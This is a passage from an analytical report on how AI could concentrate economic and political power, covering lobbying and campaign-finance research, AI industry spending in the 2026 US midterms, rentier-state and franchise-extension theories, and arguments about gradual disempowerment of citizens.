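Dependence can influence a country's laws even if nobody makes a threat. On 6 December 2026 the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned that Britain would lose access to frontier models if it passed laws to slow AI development (Mills, 2026, *UK AI Regulation Risks Cutting Britain Off Frontier Models*). He also argued that no country could restrain the global race by legislating alone.

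### Does AI favour the largest pool of capital?

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) warns that AI could lead to a "capital singularity", in which very few actors, or only one, hold most financial and market power. Information is cheap to copy, but people can still profit from knowing how to find and interpret it. If AI lets everyone do that equally well, the paper argues, the advantage goes to whoever has the money to act on what they learn. A thousand people might see from the same public research that a new battery would work, but only a few could afford the factory. Investors would then do best by pooling their capital and letting a few people or AI systems direct it.

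For this to end with one owner, larger pools of capital must keep earning higher returns than smaller ones, however large they get. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that the historical evidence on this is unsettled. They expect that AI will give larger pools the advantage, but they offer reasoning rather than data. Akimitsu's figures give their theory little support so far, since developing frontier models takes enormous amounts of capital, yet no firm had even a fifth of the use he measured. Kahn reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing, but that this is very different from leaving only one or a few companies.

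Vincent and colleagues want journalists, researchers and other producers of information to bargain collectively with AI companies over the use of their work. Like a union, such a group could refuse a deal that its members could not refuse alone. It might need an exemption from antitrust law, which can treat sellers who agree on terms as a cartel.

Merger law could stop the pooling too, if governments enforce it. Even without such laws, the buyer might have to pay high prices. McGee's account of acquisitions implies that an owner who knows a monopoly is coming can ask for a share of its profits, and that the last few owners can ask for the most because the monopoly is incomplete without them. The final purchases might then be too expensive to be worth making. Rockefeller avoided much of this cost in Cleveland by persuading owners that their refineries would soon be worthless.

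## What does concentrated money buy in a legislature?

An actor that wants to buy up its rivals needs the law to allow it, and in a democracy elected legislators write the law. The East India Company influenced Parliament with loans, gifts and friendly MPs. Companies in today's rich democracies can legally fund election campaigns, lobby, hire former officeholders and choose where to invest. They seldom pay cash for votes, because bribery is a crime.

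### Help, jobs and factories

Election money can help a spender's allies win, or frighten other politicians with the prospect of a well-funded opponent. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 2010 Citizens United decision opened the way for super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Lobbying is often closer to free labour than to pressure. A legislator who wants to regulate AI may have nobody in the office who understands it, while an AI company can send specialists to explain it and suggest wording. *The Polarization Effect of Monopsonistic Lobbying* (2025) models a single rich benefactor who sets the price of politicians' help, much as a sole employer sets wages. Two politicians who would otherwise both be centrists move apart, one to a quarter of the way along the political spectrum and the other to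 three quarters, even though voters are not polarised. If the model is right, a dominant lobbyist could change the positions politicians take as well as how they vote.

A company can also reward officials later by giving them jobs. In 1998 Citicorp merged with the insurer Travelers to form Citigroup, although the law then barred banks from merging with insurers. The Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, worked to change the law. He left office in July 1999, just after the House of Representatives passed its version of the bill, and in October joined Citigroup at $15 million a year with no operating responsibilities. *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales 2017) uses this case to show that a company can influence officials without paying them while they are in office. Citigroup need not have promised Rubin anything, since officials can see which companies hire former officials. Zingales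 adds that an implied promise of a job is more believable from a company that is sure to survive, so economic power brings political power even when the company spends nothing.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a "privileged position" in democracies whether or not it lobbies. Governments need jobs and growth to win elections, but in a market economy they cannot order anyone to invest. If a tax makes investment unattractive, firms cut back, people lose their jobs and voters blame the government. Politicians can foresee this and may drop the tax.

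Thousands of firms that each respond to their own profits are not threatening the government. A single dominant investor, however, could deliberately cut its investment in one legislator's district and offer to restore it if a bill fails. Whether that would be coercion depends on whether anyone was entitled to the investment, as with the steel plant in Youngstown.

Critics of Lindblom reply that business has often lost political fights even though it could always withhold investment. The political scientist David Vogel pointed to the environmental and consumer laws that Congress passed over business opposition around 1970. The threat to invest elsewhere is also weak if the investor has nowhere better to go or if local people do not want the investment.

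### The Medici circle

Zingales argues that firms with market power have both more ability and more need to influence politics. A firm that earns high profits because it has few competitors has a lot to lose from a new law. It therefore uses its money to gain political power, and its political power to keep competitors out, which protects the profits that pay for more influence. He calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence.

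Concentration also gives firms a stronger reason to lobby. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million a year to an industry. If the industry has 100 equal firms, each gains $1 million and would rather let the others pay for the lobbying. If one firm buys the other 99, it gains the whole $100 million and would pay almost that much to keep the rule.

In *Political Power and Market Power*, Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti used American data from 1999 to 2017 to study how lobbying and campaign contributions change after mergers. They found that lobbying rose substantially and stayed higher, even though a merger can let one team do the work of two and firms that used to lobby against each other stop. The evidence for a rise in campaign contributions was weaker. Firms may sometimes merge and lobby for the same reason, such as a coming change in regulation, so the mergers may not explain the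 whole increase. The study also measures what firms spent on influence, which may differ from what they got for it.

The evidence that political power then protects market power comes mostly from individual cases. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission concluded that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search, but the commissioners voted unanimously to drop the case. Zingales notes that employees of Google and associated companies visited the White House 427 times between early 2009 and October 2015. He wonders what role the visits played, but they do not prove that Google influenced the decision. He also cites more systematic evidence, a study in which regulators were 44.7% less likely to take action against banks that lobbied, though these banks may differ from others in ways that matter to regulators.

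Zingales expects the loop to be weaker where courts, prosecutors and the media are independent, where campaign finance laws limit private money and where voters distrust big business. He thinks the United States broke it once, over about four decades. Congress banned corporations from donating directly to federal candidates in 1907, strengthened antitrust law in 1914 and split up the big banks in 1933, and Franklin Roosevelt's administration later enforced antitrust law aggressively. Zingales doesn't want business to lose all its influence, because the state may seize owners' property if they aren't organised.

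### Do donors get better meetings?

It is hard to measure what donations buy because donors mostly give to politicians who already agree with them and might have voted the same way without the money. Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem with a randomised experiment, published in 2016 as *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*.

In the summer of 2013, the liberal campaigning group CREDO Action asked 191 members of the House of Representatives for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone due to attend had donated to political campaigns. The group told a randomly chosen third of the offices that the attendees would be "local campaign donors", and told the rest that they would be "local constituents". The emails were otherwise the same.

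Among the offices that knew about the donations, 12.5% (about eight of 64) arranged a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% (about three of 127) of the others. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but with so few meetings the true size of the effect is uncertain. The offices that knew gave donors meetings with more senior people, but did not agree to meetings more often. About 52% of them agreed to some kind of meeting, compared with about 57% of the others.

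The emails did not say that the attendees had given money to the member they wanted to meet. Members may therefore have favoured them in the hope of future donations, or to discourage donations to an opponent. They may also have taken the mention of donors as a sign that the group cared more about the issue. The experiment revealed little about policy, because only nine members signed on to the bill during the study, and the proportion was the same in both experimental groups.

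For *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to local governments in five states and found no sign that donors received special treatment. Local governments are legally required to answer such requests, while members of Congress can choose whom to meet. Donors may therefore get the most favourable treatment where officials have the most discretion.

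### Whose wishes become law?

In a much-quoted study, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 proposed policy changes that national surveys had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each one, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people richer than 90% of the population, recorded which side major interest groups were on, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

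Gilens and Page found that the government adopted a change about 18% of the time when about a fifth of the affluent supported it, and about 45% of the time when four fifths did. Organised interest groups, especially business groups, also seemed to have substantial influence. The opinions of people with middle incomes made almost no difference once Gilens and Page controlled for what the affluent and interest groups wanted.

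Critics have pointed out that the affluent and the middle usually want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. On those, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the statistical method tends to underestimate the middle's influence when the two groups' opinions are so similar. Gilens has replied that people have no real influence of their own if they get what they want only when richer people also want it. He is right that agreement cannot show who has influence, but the near-even split on the 185 disagreements makes it hard to believe that the middle has none.

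The study is also a poor guide to what one enormous fortune can do. A household at the 90th percentile earned roughly $150,000 a year, which is closer to the combined salaries of two teachers than to John D. Rockefeller's income. The preferences of a few billionaires would barely register in a national survey.

### Why is there so little money in politics?

If policies are for sale, they look very cheap. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder noted that defence firms and people connected with them gave about $10.6 million to candidates and parties in the 2000 elections. The government was spending about $134 billion on defence procurement, so the donations came to less than one cent for every $100 of contracts. Lobbying costs companies little too. In 2014 Google spent $16 million on it, or 0.02% of its $80 billion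 revenue.

Ansolabehere and his co-authors concluded that most political giving is not an investment. Most of the money came from individuals who gave modest amounts, seemingly for much the same reasons that people volunteer or attend rallies. Kalla and Broockman report that, in the earlier research Ansolabehere's team surveyed, more than 75% of studies were inconclusive or found the opposite of what a market for votes would predict. If this is right, a far richer actor might spend much more and get little in return.

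Zingales suggests two other, more worrying answers. Companies may need little money because the public, which would have to resist them, is so badly organised. They may also rely on a threat they seldom have to carry out, that officials who oppose them will not find work in business later. Pivotal bribes, which can buy a majority for almost nothing, show that little money can buy a great deal of influence. But the threat is difficult to test for, because if it worked well it would rarely be carried out, and the lack of evidence would seem to support it. Zingales sensibly proposes looking at whether companies get the policies they want instead of how much they spend, although a company may get what it wants for other reasons.

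Studies may also miss some of money's influence. If donors give most to legislators whose support is in doubt and nothing to those already loyal, a study could find no link between money and votes even though the money changed votes. A legislator may also change position to keep a rich group from spending against her, so the group influences her without spending anything in her race.

### The AI industry tries spending more

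The 2026 congressional elections let researchers see what happens when an industry spends heavily. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on political money, counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the elections (*The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, 2026). Not all of that money went into races. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

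Most of the attention went to two rival networks. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and one set of national AI rules that would override state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports the industry's argument that 50 sets of rules would slow development and help China. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna also gave $25 million. The network had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

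The other network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards and had significant backing from Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit connected with the network, on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. The nonprofit said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, and its organisers attributed a recent surge to anger at Leading the Future's spending (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Each network had one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans.

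Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running in a Democratic primary in June. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him. Bores lost, but Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had punished an opponent without getting a friendlier candidate in his place.

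The table lists this race and six others that attracted AI money. The general election figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Counts differ somewhat between trackers.

| Race | Main AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | About $15m for Bores, $8.1m against | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8m for Darline Graham (Republican) from two pro-AI groups | Graham lost |
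| Florida 25th | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) from Public First; $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) from Leading the Future | Moskowitz won |
| Alabama 2nd | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary, from Public First | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado 8th | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) from Public First | Evans lost |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) from Leading the Future | Flint lost |
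| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her in the general election, from a group that wants stronger AI rules | Buckhout lost |

By the morning after the November election, the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a declared winner. By White's count, these groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of the money came from cryptocurrency groups.

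The money may have had an effect despite the losses. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), although shortly before the vote pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). Groups also tend to spend more on allies who are at risk of losing, so a candidate can attract a lot of money and lose without the money having hurt them. Nobody knows how Graham would have done without her $4.8 million.

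### When the money becomes the issue

Spending can backfire once voters know who is paying. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points. In a CNN poll in September, more than three quarters of Americans said they had fears or concerns about the growth of AI, and about 70% opposed new data centres in their area. On election day, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Companies can hardly win concessions by threatening to build elsewhere if most of a town's voters want them to. The threat may still work on a national government that is afraid of falling behind China.

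The industry had already changed its tactics. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, mostly in competitive races. Between the Bores race and 26 October, Leading the Future spent only $7.4 million on general election races, although it had $34 million in the bank. Sledge found that 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In October Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

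Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, where it was unlikely to change who won. Cryptocurrency companies had done the same for years. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) describes how their main super PAC, Fairshake, gave fairly small sums to near-certain winners to reward their loyalty and improve its own record. In 2026 Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests another reason to back sure winners, since they will be in office to meet donors.

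A group like Fairshake can also lose influence when its threats fail. In 2024 Fairshake took credit for defeating Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said that being against crypto was a good way to end a political career. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to stop Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. White thinks that much of Fairshake's influence came from legislators' fear of it, and that they now have less to fear.

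Voters cannot punish spending they don't know about. In May the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint alleging that two of Leading the Future's super PACs sent more than 90% of their spending, over $10 million, to two companies that registered in Delaware on the same day. The complaint says this concealed who was really making the groups' advertisements, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

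Smaller elections also attract less attention. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a super PAC backed by Meta, which has data centres in Texas, spent more than $1.2 million on state-level primaries there. The Campaign Legal Center argues that the AI industry had more success with the president, and that the millions of dollars it gave towards Trump's inauguration clearly gained it influence over policy. But the administration had made the industry central to its economic plans, and might have favoured it without the gifts.

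### If changing minds becomes cheap

Campaign groups spend heavily to show the same few advertisements to millions of people. AI could cheaply write, test and adjust a different message for each voter. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models how an elite would use this ability if it needed majority support for its policies but could pay to change people's minds.

Suppose 70% of the public supports the policy an elite wants this year, and there is an even chance the elite will want the opposite policy next year. The elite gets its way if at least half the public supports its policy, and getting its way is worth slightly more than 4 to it. Moving public opinion by 10 percentage points costs 1, but moving it by 20 points in one year costs 4, because each extra person is harder to persuade. If the elite leaves opinion alone this year, it has a 50% chance of paying 4 next year, which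 is 2 on average. If it lowers support to 60% this year, it pays 1 now and has a 50% chance of paying 1 more next year, which is 1.5 on average.

The elite therefore does better by dividing the public, even though it already has a majority. Kunievsky finds that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split in this model, because a divided public is the cheapest to steer. Cheaper persuasion speeds up the division and lets the elite split larger majorities. If AI cut the cost of persuasion to a quarter, spending 4 would move opinion by 40 points instead of 20, enough to turn 90% support into an even split.

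Competition can reverse this effect. If two opposed elites take turns in power, the one in office has reason to fear an evenly split public, because its rival could easily win a majority later. At the original costs of persuasion, a rival that would gain only 4 from getting its way would not pay to overturn a majority larger than 70%. The elite in office might therefore try to build a majority that large, leaving the public more united than before. With two elites, cheaper persuasion can increase or reduce polarisation, depending on factors such as where opinion starts. An actor that had outgrown every rival would be more like the single elite, which divides the public in the model.

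The model assumes that persuasion works and that people don't resent it. The midterms give reason to doubt the second assumption, at least for visible persuasion. Private conversations with an AI system would be harder for an opponent to expose than a television advertisement. Low prices for persuasion could also help a tenants' group or a small union as much as a company, unless one company controlled the best persuaders or access to them.

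### A buyer with far more money

Elon Musk's spending in the Texas Senate race came closest to showing what an extremely large fortune can do in an open election. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he spent more than $200 million to help elect the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton. Paxton lost by about 10 points. His opponent, James Talarico, made an advertisement in front of a wall of televisions showing the attacks Musk had paid for. Logan Phillips, an election forecaster, told Gioino that outside spending has long been a poor predictor of results, and that money from ordinary donors predicts them better. That is partly because popular candidates attract small donations, so the pattern does not show that small donations win elections.

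Musk spent about $450 million on the elections, which is about a thousandth of his fortune if that fortune is as large relative to the American economy as Rockefeller's was. Congressional campaigns spent $3.7 billion in 2012, and an actor with an income of $1 trillion a year could spend ten times that with less than 4% of its income. But it would probably get much less than ten times the effect, because voters can watch only so many advertisements and more spending would make the spender a bigger issue in the campaign.

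A dominant actor would have other advantages that Musk and the AI companies did not have in 2026. Two rival networks in the AI industry spent millions against each other, so a legislator who offended one could hope for help from the other. An actor that had outgrown all its rivals would face no competing spender of similar size. Its job offers to officials would also matter more. Zingales expects a company to have more influence if it is one of few employers for a particular skill, because officials with that skill have few other places to work.

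Rivals also limit the influence an actor can gain through expertise and investment. Legislators can check one company's advice against another's only while there are several companies to ask. A region can ignore one investor's threat to leave if others want to come. An actor that employed most of a country's AI specialists and financed most of its new factories might not need to spend anything on elections, because whoever won would have to deal with it.

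## What happens to representation when a government no longer needs its people's work or taxes?

In 2026 voters could still defeat candidates whom very rich companies had paid to support. How long they keep that power may depend on why governments gave it to them. Some scholars think rulers shared power because they needed things that ordinary people could withhold, and several writers on AI worry that this need could disappear. Their argument has four steps:

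1. Rulers conceded representation to get taxes, work and soldiers from people who could refuse to supply them.
2. AI and robots could do most of the work and the fighting, and whoever owns them could pay most of the taxes.
3. Ordinary people would then have little left to withhold.
4. Governments would have less reason to listen to them, and might eventually stop.

### Taxpayers who could leave

A government that wants revenue may do better by bargaining with taxpayers than by taking their money. *A Note on Taxation, Development and Representative Government* (Bates and Lien, 1985) models such bargains, based on the history of parliaments in western Europe.

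Suppose a king taxes all property at 30% and wants to fight a war that is worth 10 to him. Merchants and landowners each own property worth 100, and both groups oppose the war. If he fights it, the merchants will move half their goods abroad, which would cost him 15 in tax. The landowners cannot move their fields, so he could ignore them without losing any tax. The king gives up the war only because the merchants can move their goods.

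Bates and Lien conclude that citizens can get better bargains from governments when their assets are more mobile. Particular groups can even gain control over policy this way. This helps explain why merchants had influence over kings, but not why labourers, who owned little they could move, got the vote. If AI companies come to pay most of the taxes, the theory predicts that governments will defer to those companies rather than to the workers they have replaced.

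### Why the rich gave away votes instead of money

Fear of revolution better explains why labourers got the vote. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that nineteenth-century elites let poorer men vote to prevent a revolution. The elites could have handed out money instead, but the poor had no reason to believe the money would keep coming once the danger had passed.

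Suppose a poor person earns 10 a year, and taxes on the rich could raise this to 16. A revolution would give that person 14 a year, because it would destroy some of the country's wealth. The poor are organised enough to revolt only in some years, and the rich share their money only in those years. If the poor can revolt one year in five, a poor person averages 11.2 a year and would do better by revolting when the chance comes. With a permanent vote, the poor can set the taxes themselves and get 16 every year, so they have no reason to revolt.

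A stronger threat of revolt can make the poor less likely to get the vote. If the poor could revolt in four years out of five, occasional sharing would bring them 14.8 on average, and the rich could prevent a revolt without giving up power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why nineteenth-century Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state before it got democracy. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that they later corrected their formal statement of when each outcome occurs, but this example's comparison does not depend on that statement.

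Britain fits the theory fairly well. Riots preceded the reforms of 1832 and 1867, and Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927, although the First World War must account for some of that. Acemoglu and Robinson also consider the theory that politicians extended the vote to win elections, but they point out that the Conservatives passed the 1867 reform and lost the election the next year.

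The link between unrest and reform is loose, however. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* mentions many large demonstrations that produced no obvious reform. The model also treats the poor as a single player, so it leaves out how hard it is to get people to revolt together.

If machines could put down any revolt, the theory implies that rulers would not need to make new concessions. It is less useful for judging whether people could keep the rights they already have, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote back.

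### What oil did to democracy

Oil-rich countries are the closest test of what happens when a government stops needing its people's taxes. Political scientists call a state a rentier state if it lives on income from a resource it controls and so depends little on taxes. The governments of Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Libya and several other countries have at times received more than half their revenue from oil.

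Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule. The pattern held outside the Middle East and for other minerals, but not for other commodities. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and crop income mostly goes to private owners rather than the state.

Ross tested several explanations. A government with oil money can keep taxes low so that people make fewer demands, keep them content with patronage, and spend more on police and soldiers. Oil-based growth may also fail to bring the social and cultural changes that usually lead to democracy. He found at least limited support for all of these, so even if oil does harm democracy, the loss of bargaining over taxes may be only part of the reason. He quotes a sceptic, John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the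 Middle East had caused revolts but little pressure for democracy.

Comparing countries can mislead, since a country may be undemocratic for reasons older than its oil industry. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared each country with its own past, using data that went back to 1800 in some cases. They found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not make countries less democratic in the long run, and some of their results suggested that it helped. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only around the 1970s, when governments took over oilfields from foreign companies and started to receive most of the profits. Data from earlier decades, they argued, would hide the effect.

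Researchers still disagree about how oil affects democracy, but their views are closer than they seem. In *Oil and Democracy in Russia*, Treisman finds that in countries with an established oil industry, even large increases in mineral income have only a minor effect on the type of government. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that states that were already fairly democratic did not. Oil probably helps some autocrats stay in power, but there is little evidence that it brings down established democracies.

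Norway is the usual example of a country that stayed democratic despite its oil. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, not much less than the share the Democratic Republic of Congo gets from mining. But when Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Its success shows that good institutions can survive a windfall. But Norwegians still do most of the country's work, and most state revenue comes from sources other than oil, so Norway's success doesn't show that those institutions would survive if the government stopped needing its people.

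### Clinics without a vote

Governments that don't need their people's taxes sometimes look after them anyway. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which uses oil states as a warning about AI, asserts that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is hard to reconcile with Oman's record under Sultan Qaboos, when deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year, but its infant deaths fell only from 263 per 1,000 to 109.

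The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Rulers who face a credible threat spend money on the public, while those who feel safe keep it for themselves and a small circle. Omanis got clinics and schools, but not the power to replace the sultan. A similar bargain might keep people in an automated economy comfortable for as long as the government feared they could revolt.

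### From oil to AI

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could have a similar effect on countries that have never had much oil. In their view, powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can strengthen or threaten those organisations' hold on power. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. If AI did the work instead, schools would no longer bring in revenue. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, but the government would have no financial reason to pay for them, and many parents would have no wages to pay with.

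Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. Oil can run out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to staff its wells, offices and army. AI could replace those people. It could also help a government spot a revolt early and defeat it with drones, so Drago and Laine doubt that fear of a revolt would make future autocrats as generous as Oman's.

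They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. If governments began to depend on taxes from AI companies as Saudi Arabia depends on oil, that would be a sign that the curse was taking hold.

But AI companies may not be able to collect income as reliably as the owner of an oilfield, because an AI model loses value whenever a rival releases a better or cheaper one. Strong competition could pass most of the gains to customers, and governments would then have many businesses to tax rather than a few. Competition would still not bring back the wages of people whose work nobody needed, so a government could stop depending on workers without coming to depend on any one company.

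### Losing influence when nobody is taking it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose most of their influence even if no actor outgrows the rest or tries to seize power. People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting, but also because institutions need them. A government cannot treat the public too badly if its police and soldiers come from that public, because they might refuse orders or stand aside while somebody else overthrows it. The law also depends on judges and officials, who use their own judgement when they apply it.

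Every institution might have a sensible reason to replace the people who work for it with AI. A ministry could make decisions faster, an army could keep up with a rival country's, and a company could avoid losing customers to a cheaper competitor. Together, these choices could produce a state that can run without its citizens, even if nobody wanted that. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to propose and draft laws and explain existing ones.

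Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a guaranteed income paid from taxes on AI companies would make people dependent on the government after they had lost their leverage as taxpayers. *Token Taxes* proposes taxing AI by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes, and introducing the tax before governments lose the incentive to pass it. Norway's experience supports acting early, but the tax would make the government more reliant on AI for revenue.

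The argument is hard to test because no modern state has run without most of its people. It also holds only if AI replaces people in nearly every important role. If the police still had to be human, for example, officers would keep their leverage over the government, though other citizens might not benefit.

Gradual disempowerment need not involve coercion by Zimmerman's test, since nobody has deliberately removed anyone's alternatives. But it would make coercion easier for an actor that pulled ahead, because a country whose soldiers and officials could not refuse an order would put up less resistance.

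### If one company pays most of the taxes

Suppose a government collects 100 a year in taxes, and a new safety law would lead one AI company to move a third of its business abroad. If the company pays 6 of the 100, the government loses 2, and rival companies may take over the customers and replace some of that revenue. If the company pays 60, the government loses 20, and there may be no rival to replace it. In that case, a legislature might drop the law even if the company made no threat. Much smaller sums have protected a company before. Duties on tea, for example, protected the East India Company's China monopoly.

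In the fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, AI companies supply most of America's federal tax revenue by 2032. The president proposes to block a merger that would put 60% of the computing behind American AI under one owner. A council on which one of the merging companies holds seats then produces economic models that predict economic collapse and a Chinese lead, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The president's problem follows from Bates and Lien's theory, because a government that depends on one taxpayer has to take that taxpayer's warnings seriously, even if it suspects they are self-serving.

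The company would also depend on the government. It can quickly move its profits or a copy of its software to another country, but its data centres and power stations have to stay where they are, like the landowners' fields. A government could tax them heavily or seize them, much as oil-producing states took over foreign companies' oilfields. If it seized them, it would own the source of its revenue and need its citizens even less. Whether the company or the government prevailed, citizens would depend on their votes to influence it.

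### How much could a vote do on its own?

Voters would still have the legal right to tax and regulate whoever owned the machines. 80,000 Hours lists the electorate, civil society and the media among those who would try very hard to defend the power they have now. People can also have political influence without working. Retired people produce little that governments can tax, yet politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. But retired people may be safer than people in an automated economy would be, because most workers expect to retire and want pensions to survive.

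Rich democracies have also tended to survive. Adam Przeworski and his colleagues found that between 1950 and 1990, no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975. But all those countries needed their people to work, so their record isn't enough to tell what would happen in a country that didn't.

Some of Acemoglu and Robinson's examples show how voters can lose power. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, but new restrictions took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and Louis Napoleon staged a coup in 1851. In Germany after 1870, all men over 25 could vote, but the parliament they elected could not appoint ministers or discuss foreign policy. A dominant actor might prefer to keep elections and limit parliament's powers, as Germany did, because abolishing elections would give people an obvious reason to resist.

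### Would officials look after people anyway?

Officials care about more than revenue and revolts. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that British women got the vote mostly because attitudes had changed, since the suffragettes never posed a serious threat of revolution. They add that giving women the vote did not greatly affect redistribution from rich to poor. This suggests that conviction may be enough to extend the vote when doing so costs the rich little money.

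Supporting everyone might become cheap relative to the size of the economy. If it costs 60 when the economy produces 100, the same support would take only 6% of output once the economy produced 1,000. Drago and Laine object that countries compete, so one that paid its citizens an income could fall behind those that invested the money in AI. A cost of 6% seems too small to decide that competition, but it might not stay that low. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI businesses could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, which would make food and housing more expensive even as total output rose.

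Even if one official supports a basic income out of conviction, the next may not, and people whose work and taxes the government no longer needs would find it hard to make that successor keep paying it.

### Owning the machines

People might recover some leverage if they owned part of the capital that replaced them. If millions of citizens lived on dividends from AI companies, the government would need to tax that income. Bates and Lien's reasoning implies that it would treat these shareholders better if they could move their money abroad.

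It would matter a great deal who held the shares. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per person, so a return of 3% would bring in about $9,000 a year for each Norwegian. But the state owns the fund, and no citizen can withdraw a share of it. That works well while Norwegians control their government through elections. If they lost that control, the fund would give the government an income it could spend without their consent.

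Shares in people's own names would avoid this problem, but people without wages might have to sell them to pay for an emergency, and a dominant actor could buy them from one person at a time. Small shareholders would also have to act together to influence a company, just as workers do. People would need to get their shares while they still had wages to save or enough political power to demand them.

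## Could one country or company outgrow the rest of the world?

An actor would have to become far richer than anyone is now before it could buy out the shareholders of a whole economy. Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI, examines whether a country or a company could grow its economic output beyond that of everyone else combined in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI probably could through growth alone, but only if it worked hard to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a company is less likely to do so. Davidson looks only at the economics and leaves out military and political resistance.

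### When a lead widens by itself

Economic growth has been roughly exponential in recent history, meaning that output has risen by a similar percentage each year. If two economies grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes stay the same. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and it still would be after a century of equal growth.

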